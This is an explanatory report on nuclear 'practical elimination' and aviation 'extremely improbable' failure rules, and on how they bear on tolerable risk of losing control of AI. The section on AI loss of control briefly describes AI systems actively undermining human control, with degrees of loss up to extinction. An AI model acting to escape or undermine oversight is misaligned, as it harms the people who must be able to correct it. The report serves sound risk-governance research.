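# Practical elimination and catastrophic failure limits in nuclear and aviation safety, and their use for AI loss of control

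## What do the two rules require, and what does it mean to put catastrophe first?

One accident in nuclear power or commercial aviation can kill many people, and regulators in both industries have written a special rule for the worst accidents. The nuclear rule, called practical elimination, requires the designer of a new reactor to show that an accident releasing a large amount of radioactivity, or releasing it too early to protect the people nearby, is either physically impossible or, with high confidence, extremely unlikely. The aviation rule requires the manufacturer to show that any failure of an aircraft's systems that would cause multiple deaths is "extremely improbable", which US guidance puts at about one in a billion per flight hour. AI policy researchers now cite both industries when they ask how much risk of losing control of AI people should tolerate.

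### How a reactor accident reaches the public

A power reactor holds its radioactive material behind several barriers. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which publishes international nuclear safety standards, lists them in a 2024 safety report on defence in depth: the fuel itself, the metal cladding around it, the pressure boundary of the cooling system, and the containment, which is the strong sealed structure around the reactor.

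Nuclear fuel keeps giving off heat after the chain reaction stops. If a reactor loses its cooling for long enough, the cladding fails, the core melts, and the melt can go through the steel reactor vessel. The containment is then the only remaining barrier. A steam or hydrogen explosion can break it early in the accident. Later, the molten core can eat through the concrete floor, or pressure can build up because nothing is removing the heat. Radioactivity can also bypass the containment through ruptured steam generator tubes, a connected pipe that leads outside, or a hatch left open while the plant is shut down. The IAEA's *Design Extension Conditions and the Concept of Practical Elimination* (2024), the guide that explains the nuclear rule, includes all of these. It also includes spent fuel pools, because fuel there can overheat if the water no longer covers it, and some plants have no containment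 around the pool.

The main protection against all this is defence in depth, a series of largely independent layers, so that one failure does not lead to disaster. The IAEA counts five levels.

| Level | Aim | Main means |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Prevent failures and abnormal operation | Robust design, quality of construction, operating limits |
| 2 | Detect failures and bring abnormal operation back under control | Monitoring, limitation and protection systems |
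| 3 | Control accidents before the core melts | Safety systems, with extra features for multiple failures |
| 4 | Limit the consequences once the core has melted | Dedicated features that keep the containment intact |
| 5 | Protect people from a significant release | Emergency plans on and off the site |

(Some countries draw the line between levels 3 and 4 elsewhere, and put every accident beyond the original design basis in level 4. The hardware is much the same.)

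The scheme depends on the layers being independent. If one flood disables every backup generator, several layers fail at once, which engineers call a common cause failure. The IAEA requires independence only "as far as is practicable" and acknowledges in the guide that full independence may be hard to achieve.

Practical elimination deals with the accidents that this arrangement cannot handle. If the containment is open, bypassed or broken when the core melts, level 4 cannot work, and there may be too little time for level 5. The designer must therefore prevent such sequences from arising. The IAEA prefers a demonstration that the sequence is physically impossible, but accepts "extremely unlikely, with a high level of confidence" where no such demonstration exists. It also warns against treating the rule as a substitute for the other layers, so a plant that has practically eliminated its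 worst accidents still needs an emergency plan.

The rule covers two kinds of radioactive release. A large release is one for which protective measures limited in time and area would not be enough to protect people and the environment. An early release is one that calls for off-site measures that are unlikely to be fully effective in time. The IAEA does not set a quantity of radioactivity for either, and national regulators have filled this gap in different ways. The agency also does not attach a single number to "extremely unlikely". Its standards do not bind states by themselves, though most states with nuclear plants draw on them. The rule applies in full only to new designs.

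### The aviation rule

Aviation regulators start from the failure condition, which is an effect that one or more failures or errors have on the aircraft or the people in it, such as the loss of all means of steering. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sorts failure conditions by severity, from those with no effect on safety to catastrophic ones, and requires more severe ones to be less likely. A catastrophic failure condition would cause two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft.

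For large aeroplanes, US regulation requires that every catastrophic failure condition be extremely improbable and not result from any single failure. The FAA's current explanation, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), defines "extremely improbable" as not expected to occur in the whole operational life of all aircraft of the type, with an average probability per flight hour on the order of one in a billion (10⁻⁹) or less. A further provision requires manufacturers to eliminate dangerous latent failures as far as practical. Nobody detects these failures when they occur, so they can remain in an aircraft for many flights until something else breaks.

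The one-in-a-billion figure comes from guidance that has no force of law, while the legal requirement is stated only in words. The FAA treats a calculation that meets the figure as some evidence of compliance, but not necessarily enough.

The figure applies to each catastrophic failure condition separately, so it is not the chance that an aeroplane will crash. It concerns the aircraft's systems, while other rules govern structural strength and handling. Among outside events, the analysis includes lightning, ice and birds but excludes sabotage and other intentional acts.

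### Reactor-years and flight hours

Both industries state risk as a frequency, the number of events per unit of exposure. The unit is the reactor-year (one reactor operating for one year) for reactors and the flight hour for aircraft. To convert a frequency into a probability, you need to know the total exposure. With a frequency f and an exposure T, the expected number of events is f × T, and the probability of at least one is 1 − e^(−fT), which is close to f × T when f × T is small.

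The IAEA says a typical goal for new plants is less than one core damage accident per 100,000 reactor-years (10⁻⁵ per reactor-year). The small risk at each reactor adds up across many reactors. If 400 reactors each had exactly that accident rate and ran for 40 years, they would accumulate 16,000 reactor-years and 0.16 expected accidents. The chance of at least one core damage accident would be about 15 per cent.

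Writers on AI often list limits from different industries one after another. For example, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the aviation figure and then a British nuclear one, under which a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. These are fair examples of how limits vary, but they are not points on one scale, and a conversion shows how misleading it is to read them that way.

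The aviation limit of one in a billion per flight hour can't be compared directly with the nuclear figure of one in 100,000 per reactor-year, because the units differ and the aviation limit covers only one failure condition. The aviation number is 10,000 times smaller, but if an airliner flies 3,000 hours a year, the limit becomes 3 × 10⁻⁶ per aircraft-year, which is only about three times smaller than the nuclear figure. If the aircraft also has ten catastrophic failure conditions, each exactly at the limit and independent of the rest, the total is 3 × 10⁻⁵ per aircraft-year, or three times the nuclear figure.

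Even that comparison is not valid, because the figures refer to different events. In aviation, a catastrophic failure condition means deaths on board. Core damage may hurt nobody if the containment holds, but could contaminate a region if it fails. The British figure is for the death of an individual. Comparing them properly would require choosing one event, population and period, and recalculating every number on that basis. A limit for AI would need the same choices, and "one in a billion" means little until someone specifies whether it is per model, per year or per hour of use.

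### Three ways to rank a choice

The numerical limits depend on a value judgment about how much weight to give a small chance of disaster against ordinary costs and benefits. Koessler and colleagues observe that any criterion for accepting risk may carry an ethical viewpoint, which people rarely make explicit. Three rules cover most approaches to this judgment.

The expected value of an option is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Someone who ranks options by expected value will accept a higher chance of disaster if the savings are big enough.

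Lexical priority ranks concerns so that no gain in a lower one can make up for any loss in a higher one. The name comes from dictionary order, where the second letters of two words matter only if their first letters are the same. If safety is the higher concern, cost matters only when choosing between equally safe options.

A quasi-lexical criterion gives a concern priority until an option meets a set threshold, and allows trade-offs after that. Once the chance of disaster is below the threshold, it is weighed against other considerations.

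For example, a plant could be built to either of two designs, and a disaster at either is valued at $500 billion. Design A costs $4 billion and has a one in 10,000 chance of disaster over its life. Design B costs $4.3 billion and has a one in a million chance. The expected loss from disaster is $50 million for A and $500,000 for B, which brings the total to $4.05 billion for A and just over $4.3 billion for B. Expected value therefore favours A, but lexical priority favours B and would still do so if B cost ten times as much.

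The quasi-lexical answer depends on the threshold. If the threshold is one in 100,000, A fails and B is best. If it is one in 1,000, both designs pass and A is best because it costs less. With two designs there are only two possible rankings, so the criterion always agrees with one of the other rules. With a third design, all three rules can disagree. Suppose C costs $9 billion and has a one in ten million chance of disaster, and the threshold is one in 100,000. A is still best by expected value, and C is best under lexical priority. B is best under the quasi-lexical criterion, because B and C both pass and B is far cheaper.

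| Design | Cost | Chance of disaster | Cost plus expected loss | Chosen under |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | $4.0 billion | 1 in 10,000 | $4.05 billion | Expected value |
| B | $4.3 billion | 1 in 1,000,000 | about $4.3 billion | Quasi-lexical criterion (threshold 1 in 100,000) |
| C | $9.0 billion | 1 in 10,000,000 | about $9.0 billion | Lexical priority |

Expected value can also put heavy weight on disaster, and it would have favoured B over A if the loss had been above roughly $3 trillion. But it requires a price for the disaster and a probability that one can trust, and both are hard to get for very rare and very large events. A quasi-lexical criterion can reject a design that misses the threshold without a price for the disaster, but it still requires the probability.

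As written, both safety rules look quasi-lexical. An aircraft manufacturer cannot justify a catastrophic failure condition with a probability of one in a million per flight hour by arguing that it makes tickets cheaper, and neither rule requires designers to spend without limit on safety. The nuclear rule is less clearly quasi-lexical because the IAEA does not let a designer stop at a numerical target while further "reasonably practicable" measures remain, and judging what is practicable involves considering cost. Whether regulators apply the rules as written is disputed.

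### Losing control of AI

AI loss of control is a situation in which AI systems act outside human control and regaining it is very costly or impossible. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) uses a similar definition and bases its response plan on the difference between "extremely costly" and "impossible". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses a slightly different test, that there is no clear path to regaining control. Its definition covers both cases where people passively cede control and cases where AI systems actively undermine it.

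These differences matter for a tolerance rule. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research reviewed the existing definitions and found no consensus, especially on whether loss of control has to be irreversible. They propose three degrees. "Deviation" causes some harm and is fairly easy to contain, "bounded" loss of control does great damage and is difficult but possible to contain, and "strict" loss of control is permanent and maximally severe, such as human extinction. It would make sense to set different limits for these degrees, as the FAA does for different failure conditions.

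Stix and colleagues also looked at how older industries use the term "loss of control", but found little help. In aviation, it can mean that an aircraft has left its intended flight path. In nuclear safety, it can mean a runaway chain reaction or a lost radioactive source.

The tolerance rules used in nuclear and aviation safety have attracted more interest than the vocabulary because AI companies seem to lack similar rules. A few companies make the decisions that matter most, such as whether to release a model, and each decision accepts some risk. Yet when Koessler and colleagues looked in 2024, the companies did not appear to have stated what likelihood and severity of harm they would accept. They relied on capability thresholds, which tie safety measures to what a model can do. At a summit in Seoul that year, 16 companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable,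 but they could choose whether to define those thresholds by risk, capability or something else. Aviation and nuclear regulators already had explicit limits and applied them before a machine went into service, a stage roughly comparable to the point at which a developer is about to release a model. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) draws the same contrast between AI and these industries.

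Proponents of borrowing from these industries acknowledge its limits. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) includes both industries among its precedents but cautions that no single approach fits every field, since a chemical spill leads fairly directly to illness, while a risk from AI may be tied to a capability or an area of knowledge that is some steps removed from any harm. Koessler and colleagues consider limits on risk more principled than limits on capability, but they think estimates of AI risk are too unreliable to be the only basis for a decision. They recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then rely mainly on the capability thresholds to make decisions.

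## How did nuclear regulators come to demand practical elimination?

Regulators first used the term in 1993, for a planned generation of pressurised water reactors. France and Germany wanted common safety requirements for these reactors so that one design could get a licence in both countries. *Status of the Harmonisation Process of the French and German Licensing Requirements* is an inside account of the work by Frisch and Gros, who belonged to GRS and IPSN, the technical organisations that advised the German and French safety authorities. The two organisations spent about two years learning how the other country assessed safety, then drafted a common approach. Expert committees from both countries issued it in May 1993, and the authorities adopted it in June.

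The document had three main objectives. Core melts should become rarer. Accidents that could lead to large early releases should be "practically eliminated". Releases from the remaining core melts should be small enough that nobody would have to relocate permanently and nobody beyond the immediate vicinity would need emergency evacuation.

*The "practical elimination" approach of accident situations for water-cooled nuclear power reactors* (2020), from IRSN, which succeeded IPSN as France's technical safety institute, explains why regulators ask for "practical" elimination. The accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986 convinced regulators that future reactors must be able to cope with a melted core, and research on core melts suggested that they could. But in some violent accidents the containment might fail suddenly, and nobody could design a credible way to limit the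 consequences. Regulators wanted to eliminate these accidents altogether. Since a designer can prove elimination only if the accident is physically impossible, they required that the accidents be "practically" eliminated. This means that the designer must take all reasonable measures until the safety authority agrees that the accident is unlikely enough.

The requirement soon affected reactor design. If a core melts while the cooling system is still under high pressure, the melt can spray out of the reactor vessel and threaten the containment. The French and German experts therefore asked for relief valves that would bring the pressure down to between 15 and 20 bar by the time the vessel ruptured. The designers of the EPR, the reactor that came out of this cooperation, proposed a dedicated valve.

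### From "large early" to "early or large"

The IAEA took up the idea in stages. Its advisory group on nuclear safety wrote in 1996 that advanced designs should have "essentially eliminated" such accidents, and in 1999 it adopted the French and German term. *Defence in Depth and Practical Elimination of Early and Large Releases*, by Modro, Bajs and Lyubarski, traces the later steps. A 2004 IAEA guide on containments listed phenomena that new plants should practically eliminate, such as steam explosions. In 2012 the IAEA made practical elimination a requirement in SSR-2/1, its main standard for nuclear power plant design.

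The scope of the rule later widened. The texts of 1993 and 1999 concerned releases that were both large and early. If the containment would fail only after a long delay, the designer was supposed to limit the consequences. The Western European Nuclear Regulators' Association's safety objectives for new plants (WENRA, 2010) instead used the wording "early or large", and SSR-2/1 also covers both kinds. A large but late release therefore now falls under the rule, at least on paper.

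IRSN still prefers the narrower version. In a slow accident the operator has time to act and engineers understand the plant's behaviour better, so IRSN wants the designer to provide equipment that limits the release. It fears that designers might otherwise declare an accident eliminated without trying to limit its consequences. It makes an exception for spent fuel pools, which in France are outside the containment. According to WENRA's 2019 report *Practical Elimination Applied to New NPP designs*, all member countries apply practical elimination to accidents in which containment fails early, but only some apply it to late failures.

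This disagreement may matter less than it seems. The IAEA applies practical elimination only to accident sequences that designers cannot mitigate by reasonably practicable means, and it accepts that such means exist for some late failures. A designer who leaves one of these failures off the list of sequences to be practically eliminated must show that the mitigation works.

### What Fukushima changed

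WENRA published its objectives four months before the Fukushima accident of March 2011. The IAEA's standards commission approved the international rule, SSR-2/1, only a few weeks after the accident, according to the IAEA's 2023 survey of how countries apply the standard, so the accident had little influence on the text.

The agency then reviewed its requirements and found "no significant areas of weakness". The 2016 revision of SSR-2/1 kept practical elimination and strengthened the provisions around it. It requires more independence between the layers of defence, more reliable ways of removing heat, and connections for mobile pumps and generators. It also requires margins against "cliff edge effects", where a small change makes things abruptly worse, as when a flood rises slightly above a protective dike.

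Fukushima's larger effect was on the law. European regulators ran "stress tests" on their plants, and the EU then rewrote its nuclear safety directive. *Council Directive 2014/87/Euratom* (Council of the European Union, 2014) states in its recitals that the accident again demonstrated, after Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, how much depends on the containment.

### Which texts bind whom

The directive is the strongest of the international texts because EU member states must put it into national law. It requires them to pursue the objective of avoiding early and large releases, which has much the same meaning as the IAEA's objective. It applies to any installation that receives its first construction licence after 14 August 2014. The article setting the objective does not use the term "practical elimination", and governments can meet the objective without adopting the term. France had already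 imposed a similar duty by ministerial order in 2012, also without using the term.

IAEA standards are less binding. SSR-2/1 uses "shall" statements, but these bind only the agency itself, states receiving its assistance, and states that adopt them. SSG-88, the 2024 guide on practical elimination, uses "should" statements to recommend how to comply. WENRA's objectives are a common position among regulators, who apply them through their own national powers.

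In December 2013, Switzerland proposed adding a similar rule to a worldwide treaty, the Convention on Nuclear Safety (IAEA, *Summary Report*, 2015). The amendment would have required designers and builders of nuclear plants to aim to avoid releases that cause long-term contamination off the site. The parties met in Vienna in February 2015 and could not agree to change the treaty. They instead adopted the Vienna Declaration, whose principles, in the IAEA's published text, guide the parties "as appropriate". Germany's environment ministry calls these political commitments (*Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety adopted*). This made little difference to EU members because EU law already contained the principles, as Euratom pointed out in its report under the convention.

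A reactor designer in France therefore has a legal duty, while one in a country outside the EU may be subject only to a principle that the government has promised to consider.

### National limits and targets

Neither the IAEA's standards nor the other international texts give figures for a large or early release. The IAEA reports that some states define an early release for each site, based on how quickly local authorities could protect people. Others treat a release as large if it far exceeds what they would accept from a core melt.

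WENRA considered and rejected numerical objectives. It thought that they would give designers no more guidance than well-explained qualitative ones, that regulators would first need standard methods of calculation, and that meeting a numerical objective might not be enough anyway. French and German experts had similarly ruled out, in their technical guidelines of 2000, demonstrating practical elimination by compliance with a general probability cut-off.

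Designers still need something to aim at, and several countries have supplied figures. Most of those below come from the IAEA's survey.

| Country | What counts as a large release | Frequency per reactor-year | Status of the figure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Finland | More than 100 terabecquerels of caesium-137 | Below 5 × 10⁻⁷ in total | Regulatory requirement for new plants |
| South Korea | More than 100 terabecquerels of caesium-137 | At most 10⁻⁶ in total | Regulatory limit |
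| Japan | Not specified | 10⁻⁶ in total, 10⁻⁷ for each release category | Hitachi-GE's targets for one design |
| China | Not specified | 10⁻⁷ for each accident sequence | Recommended as a supplement to judgement |
| France | Off-site effects too rapid for timely protection | No general cut-off | Case-by-case judgement under a binding order |
| United States | No settled definition | Below 10⁻⁶ in total | Regulator's goal for new designs |

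These figures are not directly comparable, because the Chinese value applies to each sequence and the Finnish limit applies to the total. Although the Chinese value is lower, a plant with ten such sequences, each at 10⁻⁷, would have a total of 10⁻⁶, twice the Finnish limit.

The IAEA notes that the values it lists cover only events that start inside the plant, because some sites lack the data to estimate how often extreme natural events occur. The values would therefore exclude a tsunami like the one at Fukushima. Finnish practice appears to be broader than this note suggests, since the risk model for the Olkiluoto plant includes weather and earthquakes.

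Modro and colleagues find no agreement on what frequency is low enough to count as practical elimination. The IAEA has suggested that the best new designs can keep the frequency of large or early releases from internal events below 10⁻⁶ per year, but Modro and colleagues think that even one in a million per year may seem too high.

### Finland's definition

Finland has gone further than most countries in defining practical elimination numerically. *Practical Elimination* (Niemelä, Marjamäki and Lahtinen, 2018) describes how. All three worked for STUK, the Finnish regulator, and their figures date from 2018.

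A government decree limits releases of caesium-137 to 100 terabecquerels, to prevent long-term restrictions on large areas of land and water. Chernobyl released roughly 85,000 terabecquerels. The decree requires the possibility of exceeding the limit to be "extremely small", for which STUK's guide specifies an average frequency below 5 × 10⁻⁷ per year, or less than once in two million years of operation.

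For early releases, STUK instead requires that accidents in which the containment fails early make up only a small part of the total core damage frequency. No binding rule defines "early", so the analysts derived a definition from emergency plans. They allowed one hour to declare an emergency and inform the authorities, and four hours to carry out protective measures, so they count a release as early if it occurs within five hours of the start of the accident.

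That does not settle how large a release must be to count. Fortum, which runs the Loviisa plant, based its thresholds on the radiation dose that people nearby could receive, and counted any release above 0.1 per cent of the reactor's noble gases or 0.001 per cent of its iodine. TVO, which runs Olkiluoto, used 1 per cent for both, so its iodine threshold was a thousand times higher than Fortum's.

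Such differences did not decide which reactors passed. When Fortum varied the underlying dose limit from 1 to 100 millisieverts, its conclusions stayed the same. For Olkiluoto 3, an EPR then awaiting its operating licence, the frequency of large releases hardly changed for any caesium limit between 1 and 1,000 terabecquerels. This is because the release is far below the limit if the containment stays intact, and usually far above it if the containment fails. These results are good evidence that, for reactors of these types, the IAEA does little harm by not specifying quantities, though they don't help with choosing the frequency.

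STUK's rules require Finnish designers to take all practicable measures even where the calculated probability is already extremely low. Olkiluoto 3's calculated frequency of large releases was about 10⁻⁷ per year, a fifth of the Finnish limit. Its designers still added a second valve to the tube through which fuel leaves the containment, because a single valve stuck open during refuelling could have let radioactivity out in a severe accident.

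### The American alternative

The United States had already taken a different approach in 1986, when the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted safety goals based on the risk to people living near a plant. Reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1 per cent to an average neighbour's risk of sudden accidental death from other causes, and no more than 0.1 per cent to the risk of dying of cancer in the surrounding area. The NRC has used background rates of about 5 × 10⁻⁴ a year for fatal accidents and 2 × 10⁻³ for fatal cancers, so the goals come to 5 × 10⁻⁷ and 2 × 10⁻⁶ per person per year.

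Checking a plant against these goals directly requires modeling weather, evacuation and radiation doses, so the NRC uses simpler measures. The frequency of core damage should be below 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year, and the frequency of a large early release below 10⁻⁵. For new designs, the commission added a goal of 10⁻⁶ for large releases of any kind, although in the early 1990s its staff gave up trying to define "large".

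None of these figures is a legal limit. US law requires "adequate protection" of the public, which the NRC enforces mostly through detailed engineering rules. The NRC uses the goals to help decide whether further rules are worthwhile. NRC staff helped draft and review the IAEA's guide on practical elimination, but the commission has not made the concept a US requirement.

The American method has the advantage of a public standard for how safe is safe enough, which most of the European texts lack. Its weakness is that both goals concern deaths among people near the plant, so an accident can satisfy them while making a region uninhabitable, provided that everyone leaves in time. At Fukushima nobody died of acute radiation sickness, but the authorities evacuated more than 100,000 people. Finland's caesium limit addresses that kind of loss directly.

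US policy has since moved towards faster licensing. Congress told the NRC in 2019 to write a licensing framework for all reactor types by the end of 2027, and in 2024 told it to revise its mission statement so that regulation does not unnecessarily limit nuclear power. In May 2025 President Trump went much further with an executive order that called for decisions on new reactors within 18 months and a wholesale revision of the NRC's regulations, with final rules due by November 2026. The order also required the NRC to reconsider the assumption that any dose of radiation, however small, carries a risk proportional to its size, and the principle of keeping doses as low as reasonably achievable.

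Supporters of the reforms argue that excessive caution also does harm. According to the order, the NRC has guarded against remote risks without regard to what the country loses when it builds few reactors. Supporters add that fossil fuels kill people through air pollution every year, so delaying a reactor can also lead to deaths. Newer designs may also need less protection, because some hold less radioactive material or can cool themselves without power.

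Opponents of the order worry mainly about the regulator's independence. Edwin Lyman, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, warned that the order would compromise that independence, and that the industry itself would fail if safety stopped being a priority. This concern grew in June 2025, when the president dismissed Christopher Hanson, one of the commissioners. Fixed deadlines are hardest to justify for new types of reactor, where engineers have the least operating experience to support their estimates.

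The order did not change the 1986 goals, but a revised view of low doses could weaken them indirectly. Many of the cancer deaths that analysts predict after a large release come from small doses to many people. If the NRC stopped counting those doses, a plant's calculated risk would fall even if its hardware stayed the same.

### Reactors built to earlier standards

Most reactors now running in Europe received their licences long before 2014. For these reactors, the directive makes the EU objective a reference for the "timely implementation of reasonably practicable safety improvements", not a requirement. WENRA's *Article 8a of the EU Nuclear Safety Directive* (2017) explains what this means.

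At least every ten years, the operator compares the plant with modern standards, including those for new reactors. Wherever the plant falls short, the operator must improve it unless the effort would be grossly disproportionate to the safety benefit. The operator has to prove that disproportion, with a more rigorous argument for a larger shortfall. Some gaps will remain. One example the IAEA mentions is a system for catching a molten core outside the vessel, which designers can include in a new reactor but may be unable to fit into an old one.

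The time needed to install a safety improvement also matters. WENRA gives the example of a reactor that will close in five years and has a weakness in its cooling. A permanent automatic system would take four years to install and would protect the plant for only one year. A mobile system that workers operate by hand is less effective but could be ready in six months, so it may be the better choice.

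Some regulators will consider an argument that a safety improvement costs too much, while others refuse to consider costs at all, although a court might. WENRA advises great caution with cost-benefit analysis for large releases because the analysis depends on so many assumptions. WENRA also does not accept that an operator may skip a reasonable improvement because it is short of funds.

In 2018 the Finnish government exempted plants first licensed before 1990 from the decree's limits on severe accidents, except where applying them is justifiable given the plant's technical characteristics. The exemption covered Finland's four older reactors, which began operating between 1977 and 1980. According to Niemelä and colleagues, none of the four then met the large release limit of 5 × 10⁻⁷, and three missed the core damage limit of 10⁻⁵. All four had nevertheless become much safer since the 1980s.

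Fortum spent the 1990s preparing for a core melt at its Loviisa plant. It planned to flood the space around the reactor vessel, so that water would cool the vessel from outside and keep the melt in. A probabilistic safety assessment then showed that the plan would fail if a pipe leaked outside the containment, because the water would drain away. Fortum could not mitigate such accidents, so it had to prevent them. Between 1994 and 1996 it improved the plant's response to leaks from the reactor's cooling circuit into the steam circuit. The improvements included automatic isolation of a leaking steam generator and an extra tank of emergency water. Fortum calculated that these changes cut the frequency of core damage from such leaks by a factor of nearly 180, from 1.6 × 10⁻⁴ to 9 × 10⁻⁷ per year.

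By 2018 Loviisa's total core damage frequency was 1.3 × 10⁻⁵, slightly above the limit for new plants. Fortum had run out of effective ways to manage a melted core, so further progress depended on preventing melts. STUK granted an exemption but asked the company for concrete proposals to reduce early releases further.

The two older Olkiluoto reactors have a harder problem because their containments are small and their safety systems depend heavily on electricity. As a result, about a fifth of core damage accidents would lead to an early release. TVO found no major new way to contain a melt and turned to preventing one, including with a steam-driven pump that can work without electric power. It had already installed filtered vents, which release pressure from the containment while trapping much of the radioactivity.

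US regulators considered the same equipment for similar reactors after Fukushima and decided differently. In 2012 the NRC's staff recommended filtered vents for boiling water reactors with small containments, although the quantified safety benefits alone did not cover the cost. The commissioners ordered sturdier vents but not filters, and in 2015 they dropped a plan for a rule that might have required filtering.

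## How is a reactor release shown to be impossible or extremely unlikely?

In its guide SSG-88, the IAEA explains how to demonstrate practical elimination. The designer looks for every accident sequence that could defeat the containment, sorts them into groups, chooses equipment and procedures to prevent each group, and then shows that the sequences are physically impossible or extremely unlikely.

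### Finding the sequences

Analysts look for possible causes of a release using both a top-down and a bottom-up search. In the top-down search, they start from physical events that could break the containment, such as a hydrogen explosion, and ask what could lead to each one. They then go bottom-up through every sequence of events that could cause a severe accident and check what it would do to the containment, including the loads on its walls and how radioactivity could leak out. The bottom-up search is slower, but it can reveal sequences that analysts missed when they listed the physical events.

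Both searches have to cover every building that holds fuel and every operating mode, including refuelling, when the containment may be open. The IAEA does not let analysts drop a phenomenon just because they think it is unlikely, which makes sense because they are supposed to demonstrate that it is.

The search produces a long list, so analysts group similar sequences and study a few severe cases that cover the rest. The IAEA recommends considering five types of sequence.

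| Type of sequence | Examples | Typical protection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sudden core damage that also breaks the containment early | Rupture of the reactor vessel; runaway chain reaction | Quality of the vessel; a core that damps power surges |
| Early containment failure | Melt sprayed out at high pressure; large steam explosion; hydrogen explosion | Pressure relief valves; keeping melt away from water; devices that remove hydrogen |
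| Late containment failure | Melt eating through the floor; long loss of heat removal; gas explosion | A core catcher, or cooling of the vessel from outside; containment cooling |
| Containment bypass | Leak through a connected pipe; ruptured steam generator tubes; a hatch left open | Stronger pipes; isolation valves |
| Severe damage to fuel in a storage pool | Loss of cooling or water | A robust pool; backup cooling; no heavy loads above the fuel |

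### Choosing the protection

For each group, the designer looks for measures that industry has already shown to be feasible and that leave a margin for uncertainty. The IAEA also asks for a record of why the designer chose one option over another. It wants this work to start early, when adding a safety feature is still practical.

Safety measures can interfere with each other. After a core melt, steam in the containment helps stop hydrogen from detonating. If a cooling system condenses the steam to lower the pressure, the remaining gas may be more explosive. Operators of boiling water reactors avoid much of this problem by filling their small containments with nitrogen, which leaves little oxygen for the hydrogen to burn with. Large containments of pressurised water reactors usually have catalytic devices that combine hydrogen with oxygen at a controlled rate, and the designer must show that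 the gas will circulate past them.

The IAEA wants safety to depend on as few operator actions as possible. Where an action is unavoidable, the designer has to check that the operators would know what was happening, could reach the equipment, and would have time to spare. The plant also needs regular tests to find errors that could cause a failure months later, such as a valve left in the wrong position after maintenance. If a safety device uses electricity or cooling water, the supply must be as reliable as the device itself, unless the device can work without it.

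### Physical impossibility

The IAEA prefers a proof of physical impossibility, which must rest on the laws of nature and the reactor's inherent characteristics, not on operators or active components, such as a pump that has to start. Few accidents can be ruled out this way, but three examples show how such a proof works.

In a light water reactor, heating the core normally lowers its reactivity, which helps prevent a runaway chain reaction. Reactivity measures how far a chain reaction is from a steady state. Power rises when reactivity is positive and falls when it is negative. A simple model is ρ = ρ₀ + αΔT, where ρ₀ is the reactivity added by a disturbance, ΔT is the rise in temperature, and α is a negative number. The surge stops growing when ρ returns to zero, at ΔT = ρ₀/|α|, without an operator acting or a valve moving. If a disturbance adds 0.001 and α is −4 × 10⁻⁵ per degree, this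 happens after a rise of 25 degrees.

For this to count as physical impossibility, the feedback has to suppress the surge under every possible combination of power, coolant pressure, temperature and concentration of neutron absorber. A large enough disturbance ρ₀ could still overheat the core before the feedback took effect. The IAEA therefore expects other design measures to prevent or limit such disturbances, and it allows designers to use probabilities when assessing them. So even its leading example of physical impossibility depends partly on showing that something is extremely unlikely.

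The second example is a slug of cold or unborated water. Operators of pressurised water reactors dissolve boron in the coolant because boron absorbs neutrons. If water with too little boron collected in a pipe and a pump then swept it into the core, reactivity would jump. Cold water can have a similar effect in a core whose reactivity rises as it cools.

This accident is impossible if the largest slug that could enter the core is always smaller than the smallest slug that could cause a dangerous surge. A designer can use this argument if the size of a tank or pipe limits the slug, but not if the limit depends on a valve closing in time, because the valve is an active component. Alternatively, the designer can show that the core's own feedback would be strong enough to prevent a dangerous surge throughout the fuel cycle.

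Pressure tubes are the third example. Most power reactors hold the core in one large steel vessel, which can stay at high pressure while the fuel inside melts. A pressurised heavy water reactor instead holds its fuel in many separate tubes. If the fuel gets hot enough, the tubes fail quickly and release the pressure before much of the core has melted, so the melt cannot spray out under high pressure.

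Steam explosions, which can happen when molten core falls into water, are a harder case because the IAEA acknowledges that designers cannot rule them out in every such accident. It prefers designs that keep the melt and the water apart. But in some boiling water reactors, the melt would fall into a pool under the vessel in every severe accident. Their designers must show on physical grounds that no resulting explosion could be strong enough to break the containment.

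### Extremely unlikely, with high confidence

For most accident sequences, the designer has to show that a release is extremely unlikely rather than impossible. The IAEA wants this demonstration to rest mainly on engineering and deterministic analysis, supported by probabilities. In a deterministic analysis, engineers assume that a particular accident has started, calculate how the plant would respond, and check whether the containment survives. A probabilistic safety assessment estimates how often the accident would start and how often the protection would fail.

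High-pressure melting shows how arguments that a release is impossible and arguments that it is extremely unlikely are used together. A small leak, or coolant boiling off through a relief valve, can empty the reactor of coolant while its pressure stays high. If the core then melts through the vessel, the melt sprays out and heats the gas in the containment, and chemical reactions in the melt add more heat. Engineers call this direct containment heating.

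Designers usually rely on relief valves, as on the EPR. The deterministic part of the case must show that the valves, once open, would lower the pressure far enough and soon enough, and that the force of the discharge would not damage the containment. The probabilistic part must show that the valves would almost always open when needed.

In pressurised water reactors, operators usually open these valves manually, which avoids the risk that an automatic system opens them by mistake during normal operation and drains coolant from the reactor. The IAEA accepts manual operation because the equipment is simple and the operators have enough time to act. It expects the probabilistic assessment to include the chance that the operators fail to do so.

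The designer has to show that the protection is independent of whatever caused the accident. Suppose that accidents that could melt the core at high pressure occur with a frequency of 10⁻⁶ per reactor-year, and that the valves meant to lower the pressure fail to open one time in 100. If the valve failures are independent of the accident's cause, the frequency of a high-pressure melt is 10⁻⁸ per reactor-year. But if one in ten of these accidents starts with the loss of an electrical supply that the valves need, the valves fail in all of those cases and in 1 per cent of the others, or 10.9 per cent of the time overall. The frequency is then about 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ per reactor-year, roughly 11 times as high.

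Under the IAEA's guide, a designer who has met a national numerical target must still do the engineering analysis and look for further practicable measures. The design must also assume that the core might melt and include protection for the containment, even if core damage is very rare.

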